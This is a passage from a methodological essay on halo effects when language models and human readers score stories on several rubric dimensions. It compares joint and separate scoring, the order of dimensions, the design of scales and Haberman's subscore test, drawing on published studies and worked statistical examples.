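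Someone with a story rubric could fill these gaps by telling the judge, at random, that another reader gave the story 5 or 9 out of 10, and then asking for each dimension separately. The grammar score shouldn't depend on which number the judge saw. But even a clear effect might explain little of a strong correlation. Suppose grammar and creativity scores are unrelated, each with a standard deviation of 0.6, and seeing the higher number raises both by half a point. If half the stories got each number, the two scores would correlate at only 0.15.

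### How one score affects the next

In joint scoring, the judge's own earlier scores can work like the supplied ones. A language model writes its reply a small piece at a time, and it computes the probabilities for each piece from everything before it. For a story x and three scores written in one reply, the probability of the whole set is:

P(s₁, s₂, s₃ | x) = P(s₁ | x) × P(s₂ | x, s₁) × P(s₃ | x, s₁, s₂)

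The vertical bar means "given". The third score depends on the story and on the first two scores. With separate requests, each score depends on the story alone:

P(s₁, s₂, s₃ | x) = P(s₁ | x) × P(s₂ | x) × P(s₃ | x)

The two formulas give the same result if the judge ignores what it has already written. If it doesn't, even a modest influence from an earlier score can change the correlation substantially. Suppose that completeness and fluency scores correlate at 0.4 when the judge gives them separately. In a joint reply, the judge writes the completeness score first, and its fluency score is then a weighted average of its separate view of fluency (70 per cent) and that completeness score (30 per cent). If the separate scores have the same variance, the correlation rises to 0.67.

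Random errors spread in the same way. If a 7 and an 8 for completeness are almost equally likely and the model happens to write 7, that 7 becomes part of the input for fluency. A simple test is to have the judge score one story jointly 20 times with random sampling on. If completeness and fluency scores rise and fall together across those runs, the story can't be the reason, because it is the same every time. This test will miss the effect of an impression that is identical in every run.

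Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-4, a model from 2023, score news summaries for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance in a single reply. Its coherence and consistency scores correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts, and they attributed the difference to the influence of earlier scores on later ones.

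The gap is large, but it somewhat exaggerates GPT-4's error because the experts gave most summaries a 4 or 5 out of 5 for consistency, which left little variation to correlate. We also can't tell how much of the 0.979 came from the influence of earlier scores and how much from a general impression, because we have no equivalent figure from separate requests. In more recent work by Haldar and colleagues, two newer models scored the same four criteria in separate requests and distinguished them about as well as experts did. The models and the measure of agreement were different, so we can't conclude that the separate requests caused the improvement.

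Many current models reason at length before they answer, so they can decide on all their scores before writing the first one. If they do, one dimension influences another during the reasoning, and the order of the scores in the reply may matter less.

### Joint or separate scoring

*LLM Judges as Raters*, the audit of essay scoring, directly tests separate requests. Six of the cheaper models scored 125 Portuguese essays, with a new request for each of the five criteria. The median residual halo (the correlation left after fitting a Rasch model) fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with decreases for five of the six judges.

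The size of this drop is uncertain. Sunkavalli added the trial after registering the study and describes it as exploratory. The separate requests gave each essay one score per criterion, while in the main study each judge scored every essay at least three times. If the figure of 0.31 comes from averages over those repeated scores, the extra noise in single scores would account for some of the drop. Residual halo also depends on which scores go into the Rasch model. Still, this is the most relevant evidence for separate scoring, and it suggests that about half of the residual halo came from putting the criteria in one request.

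Feuer and colleagues scored three of their five criteria (correctness, conciseness and style) separately. The models' ratings changed dramatically but their ranking stayed largely the same, so the researchers concluded that joint scoring had not caused the problems they found. The ranking is weak evidence for that, because the models differed so much in ability that almost any procedure would put them in roughly the same order. The correlations among the separate scores would have been a better test, but the paper doesn't report them.

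Scoring each criterion separately does not necessarily make the scores more accurate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compares separate scoring with whole-rubric scoring for three inexpensive models on nine sets of texts, none of them fiction. Accuracy differed clearly in only four of 27 comparisons, and each method was more accurate in two. On essays by learners of English, two of the three models agreed with the human scores about six percentage points more often when they read the whole rubric at once. Switching methods changed between 4 and 10 percentage points more of the individual verdicts than repeating the whole-rubric request did, although the two sets of runs were eight days apart. The comparison doesn't include correlations between criteria, so separate scoring could still reduce the halo effect, but the results give no reason to expect better scores overall.

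### Impressions that return with every request

Scoring each criterion in a separate request removes the earlier scores from the judge's input, but the judge still reads the same story. If the talking pumpkin raises the grammar score, it will probably raise the creativity score too.

In the simple model of a judge's scores, the correlation was a²ρ + b², where a²ρ comes from the stories and b² from the judge's impression. With separate requests, the judge forms two impressions of the same story. If these correlate at q, the formula is the same as for two judges who partly share an impression:

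r = a²ρ + qb²

For the invented judge with the strong halo effect, a²ρ is 0.14 and b² is 0.58. The correlation stays at 0.72 if the impression is the same every time (q = 1), and falls only to 0.66 if q is 0.9. Separate requests would therefore barely lower this judge's correlation, even though most of it is a halo effect. Li and Chaturvedi also used separate requests, and other dimensions still seemed to affect their judges' scores.

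Humphry and Heldsinger (2014), in *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity*, found something similar among human raters. In a Western Australian writing test, about 200 trained raters scored some 87,000 children's stories a year on nine criteria. The total scores bunched around 9, 18 and 27, which are the totals for a child who gets all 1s, all 2s or all 3s. About 55 per cent of the children had at most two scores that differed from the rest.

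This looked like a halo effect, so Humphry and Heldsinger had 27 raters score 632 stories, each scoring only one criterion without seeing anyone else's scores. The pattern remained, so they concluded that a rater's general impression was not the main cause and turned to the rubric itself. But the experiment rules out only the influence of one score on another. Nine people who read the same clumsy story could each form a low opinion of it and let that opinion affect the one score they gave. Real dependence could contribute too, since the test covered children from about seven to eleven, and older children write better in most respects.

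### The order of the dimensions

If earlier scores influence later ones, a dimension's scores should agree less with the experts' the later it comes. Stureborg and colleagues tested this by moving coherence from first through fourth place in GPT-3.5's reply. Its Kendall correlation with the experts' coherence scores was 0.400 in first place, then 0.391, 0.359 and 0.368. Without ties, GPT-3.5 would have ordered 70 per cent of pairs of summaries as the experts did when coherence came first, and 68 per cent when it came last. The effect is small and uneven, and a difference of this size may depend on the model.

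Order seems to matter little for people as well. In *Effects of rating criteria order on the halo effect in L2 writing*, Kim (2020) had 11 newly trained Korean raters score 30 English essays for content, organisation, vocabulary and language use. Each rater scored every essay three times, in sessions at least a week apart, and couldn't go back to change a score. The correlations between criteria averaged 0.76 in the usual order, 0.79 in reverse and 0.74 in random order.

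Kim concludes that random order reduced the halo effect, mainly because the criteria differed more in average difficulty when they were scored in random order. The correlations support this only slightly, and with 30 essays a difference of 0.02 could easily be chance. The explanation is still plausible, because both fixed orders put content next to organisation and vocabulary next to language use, and a rater who has just scored one criterion may have it in mind when scoring the next.

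Four experienced teachers also scored the essays, one criterion per session, and their correlations were much lower, between 0.23 and 0.61. This could be because they scored the criteria in separate sessions or because they had more experience than the Korean raters.

Randomising the order of the dimensions is easy with a model judge, and it makes another check possible. In a list of five dimensions, any given pair is adjacent in 40 per cent of random orders. If grammar and fluency correlate more strongly when they are adjacent than when other scores come between them, part of their correlation comes from the order. If their positions make no difference, neighbouring scores probably have little influence on each other.

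### The overall score

When the judge gives an overall score first, every dimension score that follows depends partly on it. Asking for the overall score last should prevent this, because the dimension scores are already written and can only influence it. But the prompt still includes the request for an overall score, which could affect the dimension scores. Leaving out that request and computing an average afterwards, as in the conference version of Patil and colleagues' study, removes this possibility too.

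To measure how the overall score affects the dimension scores, a researcher should compare the correlations among the dimensions when the judge gives the overall score first, last or not at all. Each dimension's correlation with the overall score is less useful, because it may be high either when the overall score comes first and influences the dimension scores or when it comes last and summarises them.

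The raters in Western Australia originally gave an overall judgement before they scored the other criteria, and Humphry and Heldsinger suspected that this caused the halo. In the experiment where each rater scored a single criterion, they no longer made that judgement first, but the pattern persisted. This is weak evidence that models would do the same, since a person who hasn't written down an overall score may still have one in mind.

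### Reasons before scores

A judge who has to point to the errors in a story before scoring its grammar can base the score on those errors. If the judge gives the score first and explains it afterward, as in the prompt Stureborg and colleagues used, the explanation can't influence the score and may only justify it.

However, the kind of reasoning matters. Eldan and Li had GPT-4 write one general assessment before giving any grades. Every grade then depended on that assessment, which could have spread an overall impression across the grades instead of preventing this. It seems safer to ask the judge for a reason immediately before each score, with a short quotation from the story as evidence.

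The available results don't suggest that having judges reason before scoring solves the problem. Hu and colleagues' judges wrote an analysis before each score, and spelling mistakes still lowered their coherence scores. In Feuer and colleagues' study, the overall verdicts of judges that reasoned matched their criterion scores somewhat better, but that doesn't show that they kept the criteria apart. *LLM Judges as Raters* tried separate requests but limited each reply to 100 tokens, which left no room for reasons before the scores, so its results don't help here.

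### Definitions and scales

Unlike the other changes, rewriting the definitions can alter the true correlation. If a researcher redefines fluency as rhythm alone, the judge is scoring a different quality, which may be less related to grammar. A lower correlation would then be an improvement in the rubric, but it wouldn't show that the judge had a halo effect before. In a test of the judge, the short and long definitions should describe the same quality, with the long one adding only examples and explanation.

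Giving the judge more detail seems to help only a little. Hu and colleagues found that spillover hardly depended on how fully they defined the criteria. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports a small experiment on chatbot dialogues. Detailed instructions made scores less sensitive to the prompt's wording but only marginally more reliable. The experiment concerned how well a judge distinguishes good texts from bad on a single criterion, so it bears on halo only indirectly.

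The scale may matter more. After the trial with separate raters, Humphry and Heldsinger noticed that the descriptions of different criteria overlapped. For example, a story with a beginning and a complication earned a 2 for form, and it almost automatically had the two connected ideas needed for a 2 in organisation. They removed the overlap and tried the new descriptions on 300 stories, but the pattern weakened only modestly.

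They then abandoned the grid, in which most criteria had the same number of levels. A team studied about 100 stories and gave each criterion as many levels as they could distinguish, such as three for paragraphing and seven for vocabulary. The bunching had appeared in each of the five years before the change and did not appear in the three years after it. Humphry and Heldsinger concluded that the grid had been the main cause. Raters with too many levels may fall back on the number they have just given for another criterion.

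This result is weaker than it looks because the new rubric changed the criteria and descriptions as well as the number of levels. The halo effect could also remain even if the bunching disappeared. For example, a rater who thinks a story is average might give it 1 out of 2 for paragraphing and 3 out of 6 for vocabulary, which no longer adds up to one of the old totals.

The criteria seem to have remained closely related, since an index of internal reliability fell only from 0.96 to 0.94. If we treat that index as ordinary internal consistency, the average correlation between criteria fell from about 0.73 for the nine old ones to about 0.61 for the ten new ones. This is a real improvement, but much smaller than the change in the total scores.

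Most rubrics for generated stories use the same scale for every dimension, as Patil and colleagues did with 1 to 10. Researchers could easily test a version that gives completeness three levels (breaks off, stops abruptly, reaches an ending) and keeps ten for creativity.

### A protocol and its cost

A researcher with 200 stories and five dimensions could run the following comparison, using the same definitions throughout and not asking the judge for an overall score.

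| Procedure | Stories | Requests per story | Total requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint scoring in a fixed order, twice | 200 | 2 | 400 |
| Joint scoring in random order, twice | 200 | 2 | 400 |
| Separate scoring, twice | 200 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Separate scoring with a high and a low supplied score | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| **Total** | | | **3,800** |

At the average price per request in *LLM Judges as Raters*, this would cost about $16. Long stories, expensive models or lengthy reasoning would raise the cost. A smaller version that runs only fixed-order joint scoring and separate scoring, twice each, needs 2,400 requests.

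Separate scoring costs less than the number of requests suggests. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, it took 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, mainly because the judges had to write an explanation for every criterion under either method. If the reply contains only numbers, most of the cost comes from reading the story, and the cost ratio will be closer to the number of dimensions. Putting the story before the name of the dimension can reduce the cost, since some providers charge less for the opening of a request when it matches an earlier one.

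The researcher should use a fixed version of the model and interleave the requests for different procedures. In the audit, one update to a judge lowered its average essay score by 133 points out of 1,000, and a change like that halfway through would spoil the comparison. To calculate confidence intervals, the researcher should resample stories, keeping all the scores for each story together, because every procedure uses the same stories.

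### When the correlation falls, and when it doesn't

Suppose the comparison gives these invented results for completeness and fluency:

| | Joint | Separate |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation within the same run | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Correlation between completeness in one run and fluency in the other | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Correlation of each score with its own repeat | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The correlation falls by 0.22 in total. The first 0.06 is the difference between the two joint correlations, and it comes from random errors that affect both scores in the same reply. These errors can't affect the correlation between different runs.

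Noise explains some of the remaining fall from 0.66 to 0.50. Dividing the joint correlation of 0.66 by the scores' reliability of 0.85 gives 0.78, an estimate of the correlation without random variation between runs. If separate scoring had changed only the amount of noise, its correlation would have been 0.78 multiplied by its reliability of 0.80, or 0.62. Greater noise therefore accounts for 0.04 of the fall, and the other 0.12 is a consistent effect of scoring the dimensions together. Repeated runs overstate reliability for other purposes, but they suit this correction because it is meant to remove only the randomness between runs.

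In this example, joint scoring raised the correlation by about 0.18. The halo effect accounts for at least that much of the correlation in the joint scores, provided the judge interprets the dimensions the same way under both procedures. The remaining 0.50 could come from the stories, from overlapping definitions or from an impression the judge forms again on each request. A lower correlation also doesn't show that the new scores are better, so it's worth checking that they agree with human readers at least as well as the old ones.

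If the correlation doesn't fall, the researcher can conclude that joint scoring added little to it, within the margin of error. This doesn't rule out a halo effect, because the judge could form the same strong impression in every request. The supplied scores provide some further evidence. If telling the judge that another reader loved the story raises its grammar score, an impression can influence how this judge scores grammar, and separate requests alone are not enough to prevent that.

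Asking for each score in a separate request may even raise the correlation. A judge that sees only the word "creativity" might reward every strength of the story, because the request doesn't show that grammar and completeness have their own scores. If that happens, the researcher can list all the dimensions in every request but ask for only one score.

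## How well readers and model judges separate the qualities of fiction

Much of the best evidence on halo effects comes from essays and news summaries. Stories may be harder to score on separate dimensions, because readers' tastes differ and "creative" is vaguer than "grammatical". Researchers have collected many scores for fiction, but they usually report how well a model's scores agree with people's, and seldom how strongly the dimensions correlate with one another.

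### What agreement with people leaves open

A judge can agree well with people on every dimension without telling the dimensions apart. The data in *Art or Artifice?*, by Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023), show this. They worked with creative-writing professionals to write 14 yes-or-no tests for short stories, such as whether the ending feels earned and whether the story avoids clichés. They grouped the tests under four headings from the Torrance tests, a long-established measure of creative thinking: fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration.

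Chakrabarty and colleagues took 12 stories from the New Yorker and summarised each plot in a sentence. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote a story of similar length from every summary. Ten experts, including writing teachers and literary agents, then applied the tests, and three of them assessed each of the 48 stories. The New Yorker stories passed 84.7 per cent of the tests, and the three models' stories passed between 8.7 and 30.0 per cent.

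A judge could answer yes to all 14 questions about every New Yorker story and no to all 14 about every other story. Based on the published pass rates, this hypothetical judge would agree with an individual expert at about 0.55 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The experts agreed with one another at only 0.41, so the judge would match an expert better than another expert does, without distinguishing between the 14 questions.

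The real model judges did far worse. When the same three models applied the tests, their average agreement with the experts' majority was between −0.01 and 0.04. These figures are mainly of historical interest because the models date from 2023. The models didn't share the experts' view of which stories were good, so there is little point in asking whether they could tell the tests apart.

Newer models agree with people more on some dimensions than on others. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, studied 200 short Persian literary texts, half written by people and half by GPT-3.5. Many are a single sentence, such as "The sea of my heart is overflowing with the waves of your eyes". Five annotators scored each text from 1 to 3 on six dimensions, and seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered the same questionnaire. "Fluency" here has its Torrance meaning,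 the variety of ideas, rather than smooth prose. The figures below are all rank correlations.

| Dimension | Correlation with creativity in people's scores | Models' agreement with people, texts by people | Models' agreement with people, texts by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Attractiveness | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Emotion | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Fluency | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
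| Elaboration | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Creativity | – | 0.34 | 0.20 |

The models' scores correlated moderately with people's on originality (0.40) and hardly at all on attractiveness (0.07), although people's own scores for these two qualities correlate at 0.56. This suggests a problem with discriminant validity. The models' originality scores should correlate with people's attractiveness scores at about 0.22 (0.40 × 0.56) if the two are related only through people's originality scores. The models' originality scores might therefore predict which texts people find attractive better than the models' attractiveness scores do. This is a guess from averages, but it would be easy to check with the scores for each text.

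*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) found weak agreement on almost everything. The study used 100 stories by people from an online writing forum and 20 stories from each of five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A group of 115 readers, about two per story, scored the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions. Llama 3.3 70B scored the same stories, one dimension per request.

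On the stories by people, Llama's scores agreed most with the readers' on elaboration, with a Kendall correlation of 0.31. The correlation was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. With 100 stories, each figure is uncertain by roughly 0.15 either way, which is too much to separate elaboration from creativity, but surprise is clearly lower than elaboration. Llama's surprise scores varied more than its elaboration scores, so a lack of variation can't explain the low correlation for surprise. Tutone and colleagues suggest that elaboration is easier to judge because it is close to measurable properties such as length. Each story also had only two readers, so the human averages are noisy, which lowers agreement on every dimension.

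High agreement between a model judge and human readers wouldn't show that either separates the qualities of fiction. In *Agents' Room* (2024), Huot, Amplayo and colleagues had people with a background in writing or literature compare pairs of stories on plot, creativity, development and language. Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgements correlated with theirs at 0.85 for creativity and 0.83 for development. These correlations were apparently calculated across the different sources of stories, since the figure for individual comparisons was 0.41. But people preferred the human-written stories on all four dimensions, so a judge who ranked the sources by general quality would have agreed well with them on each. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash's agreement with the median of three annotators averaged 0.44 over four narrative qualities, slightly better than a typical annotator's 0.40. That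 makes it a reasonable substitute for one annotator, but it doesn't show whether the annotators' scores measure the four qualities separately.

### Which dimensions separate most readily

Relevance to the prompt may be easier to separate from other qualities. It had the weakest correlations with the other criteria in HANNA, although the instructions had told raters to keep it separate. There is little recent evidence. In *Constrained Semantic Decompression in LLMs through Persian Proverb-Conditioned Story Generation* (2026), three graduate students scored 80 stories based on proverbs. They agreed about as well on creativity (0.83) as on how faithfully a story conveyed its proverb (0.88), which is a form of relevance. Agreement between raters doesn't show whether the two scores moved together.

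In the study by Tutone and colleagues, the model's scores for "usefulness", meaning whether a story is a valid response to the prompt, had no correlation with its scores for creativity. But according to the published template, the request to Llama contained only the definition and the story, so Llama had to judge the fit with a prompt it hadn't seen. The missing correlation therefore doesn't show whether a model can separate relevance from creativity. Llama's usefulness scores look like guesses. For the stories by people, they averaged 3.53 with a standard deviation of about 1.7, close to the maximum of 1.9 possible with that average, so Llama must have given many stories a score near 1 and many others a score near 5.

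The evidence that readers judge a quality separately is stronger for surprise. *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025) reports readers' ratings of mystery stories, in which a fair story gives the reader a chance to work out the solution. Fairness ratings correlated at 0.65 with coherence but at −0.13 with surprise. If readers had rated every quality from one overall impression, both correlations would be positive, so the slightly negative one is good evidence that they judged surprise separately from fairness.

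Real mysteries scored much higher than generated ones for fairness, coherence and enjoyment, but not for surprise. The paper suggests that a badly constructed story can surprise readers as much as clever misdirection does. This may partly explain why surprise separates from the other dimensions, and a dimension that is distinct for this reason can be a poor measure of what the researcher wanted.

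In the Persian texts, people's scores for originality, creativity and attractiveness correlated at 0.56 to 0.58. Fluency and elaboration correlated at 0.48, but creativity and elaboration at only 0.25. HANNA had a similar pattern, with coherence and engagement the most strongly correlated pair. Readers may separate dimensions better when each names something they can point to, such as detail, a twist or a link to the prompt. They may be more likely to judge the whole story when asked whether it is "attractive", "engaging" or "creative".

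An experiment in *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity* (Sathya, Huang and Cheng, 2026) fits this only in part. Gemini 3 Pro wrote 12 stories in four tones, each tone meant to excel in one quality at the expense of the others. The qualities were adherence to the topic and tone, emotional resonance, novelty, and technical value, which covers logic and style. Each of 115 readers scored one story on a scale from 1 to 7. The intended strength of each tone is in bold.

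| Quality | Clinical stories | Melancholic stories | Surreal stories | Witty stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence | **5.95** | 5.88 | 5.10 | 5.48 |
| Resonance | 3.54 | **5.03** | 4.16 | 4.54 |
| Novelty | 4.46 | 4.59 | **5.29** | 4.70 |
| Technical value | 4.34 | 5.15 | 4.34 | **4.93** |

Three of the four tones got the highest average for their intended quality, and the surreal stories came first for novelty and last for adherence. Readers can therefore separate novelty from adherence when the stories differ on them. Resonance and value were harder to separate. The melancholic stories beat the witty ones on value as well as resonance, although Gemini had written the witty ones to excel on value. Moving stories may be better written, or being moved may raise a reader's opinion of the writing.

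Sathya and colleagues conclude that their framework captures separable components of creativity. That seems right for these stories, but Gemini had instructions to sacrifice the other qualities, and writers of ordinary stories rarely have to make that choice. The readers also saw the intended tone above the story, so they may have known what to look for.

### Experts and ordinary readers

Experts might separate the dimensions better, since they can name more of the things that can go wrong in a story. Haldar and colleagues found that experts' scores for news summaries correlated far less across criteria than online workers' scores did. The evidence for fiction is more indirect.

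The experts' answers to the Torrance tests show some separation between qualities. Claude's stories passed the coherence test more often than GPT-4's (56 against 33 per cent), but GPT-4's did better on avoiding clichés (44 against 19 per cent) and on literary devices (36 against 14 per cent). If each expert had formed one impression of a story and repeated it 14 times, the same model would have scored higher on every test. Each percentage is based on only 36 answers, so the individual gaps are uncertain.

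Other tests look redundant. Pass rates for narrative pacing and for the balance between scene and exposition differ by less than three percentage points for every writer. The definitions also overlap, since the explanation of the second test mentions keeping up a good pace.

The experts' agreement is also less impressive than it seems, because a shared view of which writers were better could account for nearly all of it. If the experts agreed only about that, and otherwise answered at random in line with each writer's pass rate, their agreement on a test would be the variance of the four pass rates divided by p(1 − p), where p is the overall pass rate. For the test of whether a story has several levels of meaning, this gives 0.128/0.198, or 0.65, and the reported agreement is 0.66. Over all 14 tests, the calculation averages 0.40, compared with the reported 0.41.

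So nearly all of the experts' agreement reflects differences between the four writers. They hardly agreed on which of one writer's stories passed a given test. The clearest exception is the test for an original theme, where the reported agreement of 0.66 is well above the 0.43 that differences between writers would produce. This doesn't prove a halo effect, since New Yorker stories may well be better in almost every way. But a researcher comparing several stories by one model could rely on few of these tests, even with expert judges.

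The experts agreed more on the number of tests a story passed than on single tests, with a correlation of 0.69. If the 14 tests were unrelated, agreement on the total would be about the same as the average for single tests. The higher figure means that the tests have something in common that different experts recognise. Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams (2023), in *A Confederacy of Models*, found a smaller rise in agreement among experienced assessors, from 0.48 on single rubric items to 0.58 on totals, though the two figures are based on different measures.

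Chakrabarty and colleagues recommend having one expert apply all 14 tests, because the total is more reproducible than any single answer. This is sensible for measuring overall creativity, but it has a drawback for profiling strengths and weaknesses, because one person's general impression can affect every answer.

*Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2024) compared different kinds of judge. Sixty people and 60 models wrote stories of about five sentences around three given words. Two trained research assistants with creative-writing experience scored 431 of the stories for creativity, originality, surprise and effectiveness. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 scored the same stories, and 96 ordinary readers scored 273 of them.

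Ordinary readers and models rated the stories written by models as more creative than those written by people, while the experts' ratings generally matched automatic measures that favoured the people's stories. Ratings by ordinary readers and models followed linguistic complexity, such as the number of words, while the experts' ratings followed complexity of meaning. A judge who scores all four dimensions by length will produce four correlated scores, so ordinary readers may have separated the dimensions less well than experts. But the paper's main comparisons concern what raised the scores, and experts who scored all four dimensions by complexity of meaning would also produce correlated scores.

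### When readers want different things

*The Reader is the Metric* questions whether averaging readers' judgments measures anything that individual readers have in mind. It combines five datasets with 101 readers in total. For each reader, a program learned to use 17 measurable features of the text, such as sentence length and variety of topics, to predict which of two stories that person would prefer. Grouping the readers by the features that mattered most produced two clusters. The first was mostly ordinary readers, for whom sentence complexity and readability counted most. The second was mostly experts, for whom variety of topics, rhetorical variety and changes of mood counted more.

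The difference between experts and ordinary readers may reflect the stories they read as well as their taste. Each dataset has its own stories and, with few exceptions in the clustering, its own kind of reader. The preferences also come from each reader's total over all dimensions, so they show what a reader values overall but not what that reader means by creativity.

In *Small Language Models can Outperform Humans in Short Creative Writing*, Marco, Rello and Gonzalo (2024) had 68 readers score film synopses for creativity without defining it, then asked what had influenced the scores. Twenty-one mentioned the writing style, including cohesion, vocabulary and fluency. Another 21 mentioned how original or predictable the story was, and 22 didn't answer.

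Averaging over such readers can create a correlation that is absent from each reader's own scores. Suppose half the readers base their creativity scores on style and their engagement scores on plot, while the other half do the opposite. If style and plot are unrelated, each reader's two scores are uncorrelated. But the average creativity and engagement scores are both an equal mix of style and plot, so apart from noise they correlate perfectly.

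Averaging across readers can also hide a correlation. If half the readers enjoy a story more when it surprises them and the other half enjoy it less, surprise and enjoyment are strongly correlated in each reader's scores, but the two groups cancel out in the averages.

To find out, researchers have to compute the correlation separately for each reader before averaging, which requires each reader to score many stories. Few studies collect enough scores per reader to do this. Readers in the study by Tutone and colleagues scored fewer than four stories each on average, and readers in the study by Sathya and colleagues scored one each.

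### Do models separate less than people?

Tutone and colleagues provide the most direct comparison because they computed correlations between the 11 dimensions for both readers and Llama. Readers' creativity scores correlated with all ten other dimensions, most strongly with qualities such as novelty, originality, surprise and value. Llama's creativity scores correlated less strongly with the other dimensions. Their strongest correlation was with elaboration, and they did not correlate with surprise at all. At first glance, Llama separated creativity from the other qualities better than readers did.

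But Llama's scores varied so little that weak correlations are to be expected. It gave all 100 stories by models a 5 for creativity, and the 100 stories by people averaged 4.90. The stories by people lost ten points in total, so at most ten of them can have scored 4 or lower. If the correlations cover all 200 stories, pooling the two groups pushes them up, because the models' stories scored higher on every dimension.

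The procedures also differed, since each reader scored a story on the whole rubric while Llama scored each dimension in a separate request. Tutone and colleagues chose separate requests because, in preliminary tests, scoring all 11 dimensions at once had produced high correlations and failed to distinguish well-written but derivative stories from rough but creative ones. A fair test would use the same procedure for readers and Llama.

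Older results weakly suggest the opposite. In 2024, Chhun and colleagues had several small models score the HANNA stories, one criterion per request. The best, Beluga-13B, had an average Kendall correlation with people's scores of 0.25 for single stories but 0.70 when it ranked the writers, close to an individual person's 0.73. A judge of general quality would produce this pattern.

In the published averages for eight writers, one of them human, relevance and surprise correlate at 0.99 when Beluga-13B is the judge and at 0.96 when Mistral-7B is. In human ratings of the ten original models, the correlation between these two criteria was about 0.58, the lowest of any pair. However, the sets of writers differ, and two very weak writers in the set of eight raise the model judges' correlations.

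Chhun and colleagues also examined Beluga-13B's explanations for its scores. The explanations formed distinct groups, one for each criterion, with suitable vocabulary such as "twist" for surprise and "emotional connection" for empathy. This is weaker evidence of separation than it seems, because the prompt had named the criterion, and a model can write about surprise while basing its score on something else. In a sample of 100 explanations, 31 made claims that the story did not support. Chhun and colleagues suggest that the models may have judged vocabulary, syntax and grammar whatever the criterion.

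The models in the study by Ismayilzada and colleagues may also have failed to separate the qualities they rated. They agreed with one another very closely on all four dimensions, at 0.86 or higher, but linguistic complexity seems to have driven their ratings. Judges who all reward long and elaborate stories will agree on creativity and on effectiveness without having to distinguish them.

There is good reason to doubt that models separate the qualities of fiction well, but not enough evidence to say that they do it worse than people. *LLM Judges as Raters* compared the residual halo of models and people on student essays. A similar comparison for stories wouldn't need new scores, because Chhun and colleagues have released about 150,000 ratings and explanations by two models for the HANNA stories, and the human ratings are public too. With six criteria and three kinds of judge, these data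 are enough to fill in a complete matrix of the kind Campbell and Fiske proposed.

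## Whether to keep, merge or rewrite the dimensions

A judge may distinguish grammar from the other dimensions but barely distinguish creativity from engagement, so it is best to decide about one pair of dimensions at a time. The table lists the most likely patterns.

| Test results | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The correlation stays about the same with separate requests and with a different judge for each dimension, and edits lower only the scores they should. | Real dependence | Keep each dimension that adds information, and report the correlation. |
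| The correlation falls when the two definitions no longer share a criterion. | Overlapping definitions | Merge the dimensions or keep the new definitions. |
| The correlation falls with separate requests, or depends on the order of the dimensions. | Halo effect from the procedure | Change the procedure and score the stories again. |
| Even with separate requests, an irrelevant edit or a supplied score moves several dimensions, and other judges react in the same way. | Halo effect that a new procedure won't remove | Stop reading the sub-scores as a diagnosis. |
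| The scores hardly vary, or change from run to run. | Unknown | Find more varied stories or a better scale before deciding. |

Several patterns can occur together. If scoring each dimension in a separate request lowers a correlation but doesn't remove it, the researcher should switch to separate requests and then test what causes the remaining correlation.

Dimensions with overlapping definitions can be merged if nobody would act on the difference between them, and should be rewritten if somebody would. For example, grammar and fluency can be merged for a reader who only wants clean prose, but fluency should be redefined as rhythm if that reader would fix clumsy rhythm and bad grammar in different ways.

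A strong correlation is not enough reason to drop a dimension, especially one with its own pass mark. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports that five criteria probably reflect only two or three underlying factors. Yet each criterion contributed to the decision to accept or reject the work, and three did so mainly by blocking work at particular thresholds. A publisher who rejects every ungrammatical story needs a grammar score, even if it correlates strongly with the other scores.

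### Haberman's test

Even if the dependence is real, a sub-score may not be worth reporting. When complete stories are nearly always fluent, the total can predict a story's true completeness better than the completeness score does, because adding several scores cancels some of the noise. *When Can Subscores Have Value?* (Haberman, 2008) therefore proposes reporting a sub-score only if it predicts its own true value better than the total does.

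The true value is the average score a story would get if the judge could score it endlessly. To measure how well a score predicts it, Haberman used the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE), which compares the prediction with simply guessing the average for every story. A PRMSE of 0 means that the score is no better than guessing, and 1 means that it predicts perfectly. The sub-score's own PRMSE equals its reliability. For the total, it is:

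PRMSE of total = (covariance of true sub-score and total)² / (variance of true sub-score × variance of total)

Suppose a rubric has five dimensions, each with a variance of 1 and a reliability of 0.80, and every pair correlates at 0.72. If the errors on different dimensions are unrelated, the calculation for completeness is:

1. The variance of true completeness is 0.80.
2. The covariance of true completeness with the total is 0.80 + 4 × 0.72, or 3.68.
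3. The variance of the total is 5 + 20 × 0.72, or 19.4.
4. The PRMSE of the total is 3.68² / (0.80 × 19.4), or 0.87.

The completeness score's PRMSE is only 0.80, so it isn't worth reporting. It would pass if the correlations between dimensions were below about 0.65.

Many sub-scores on real tests fail too. *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011) gives the example of an exam for prospective primary school teachers. The maths score passed, at 0.85 against 0.76 for the total, but the reading, social studies and science scores did not. In a survey of 25 tests, 16 had no sub-score that passed. Simulations suggest that a sub-score needs about 20 questions and a correlation with other sub-scores, corrected for noise, below about 0.85. The number of questions doesn't carry over directly to a judge who gives one score per dimension, but the limit on the correlation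 is a useful first guide. In the example with five dimensions, the corrected correlation is 0.72/0.80, or 0.90, which is above that limit.

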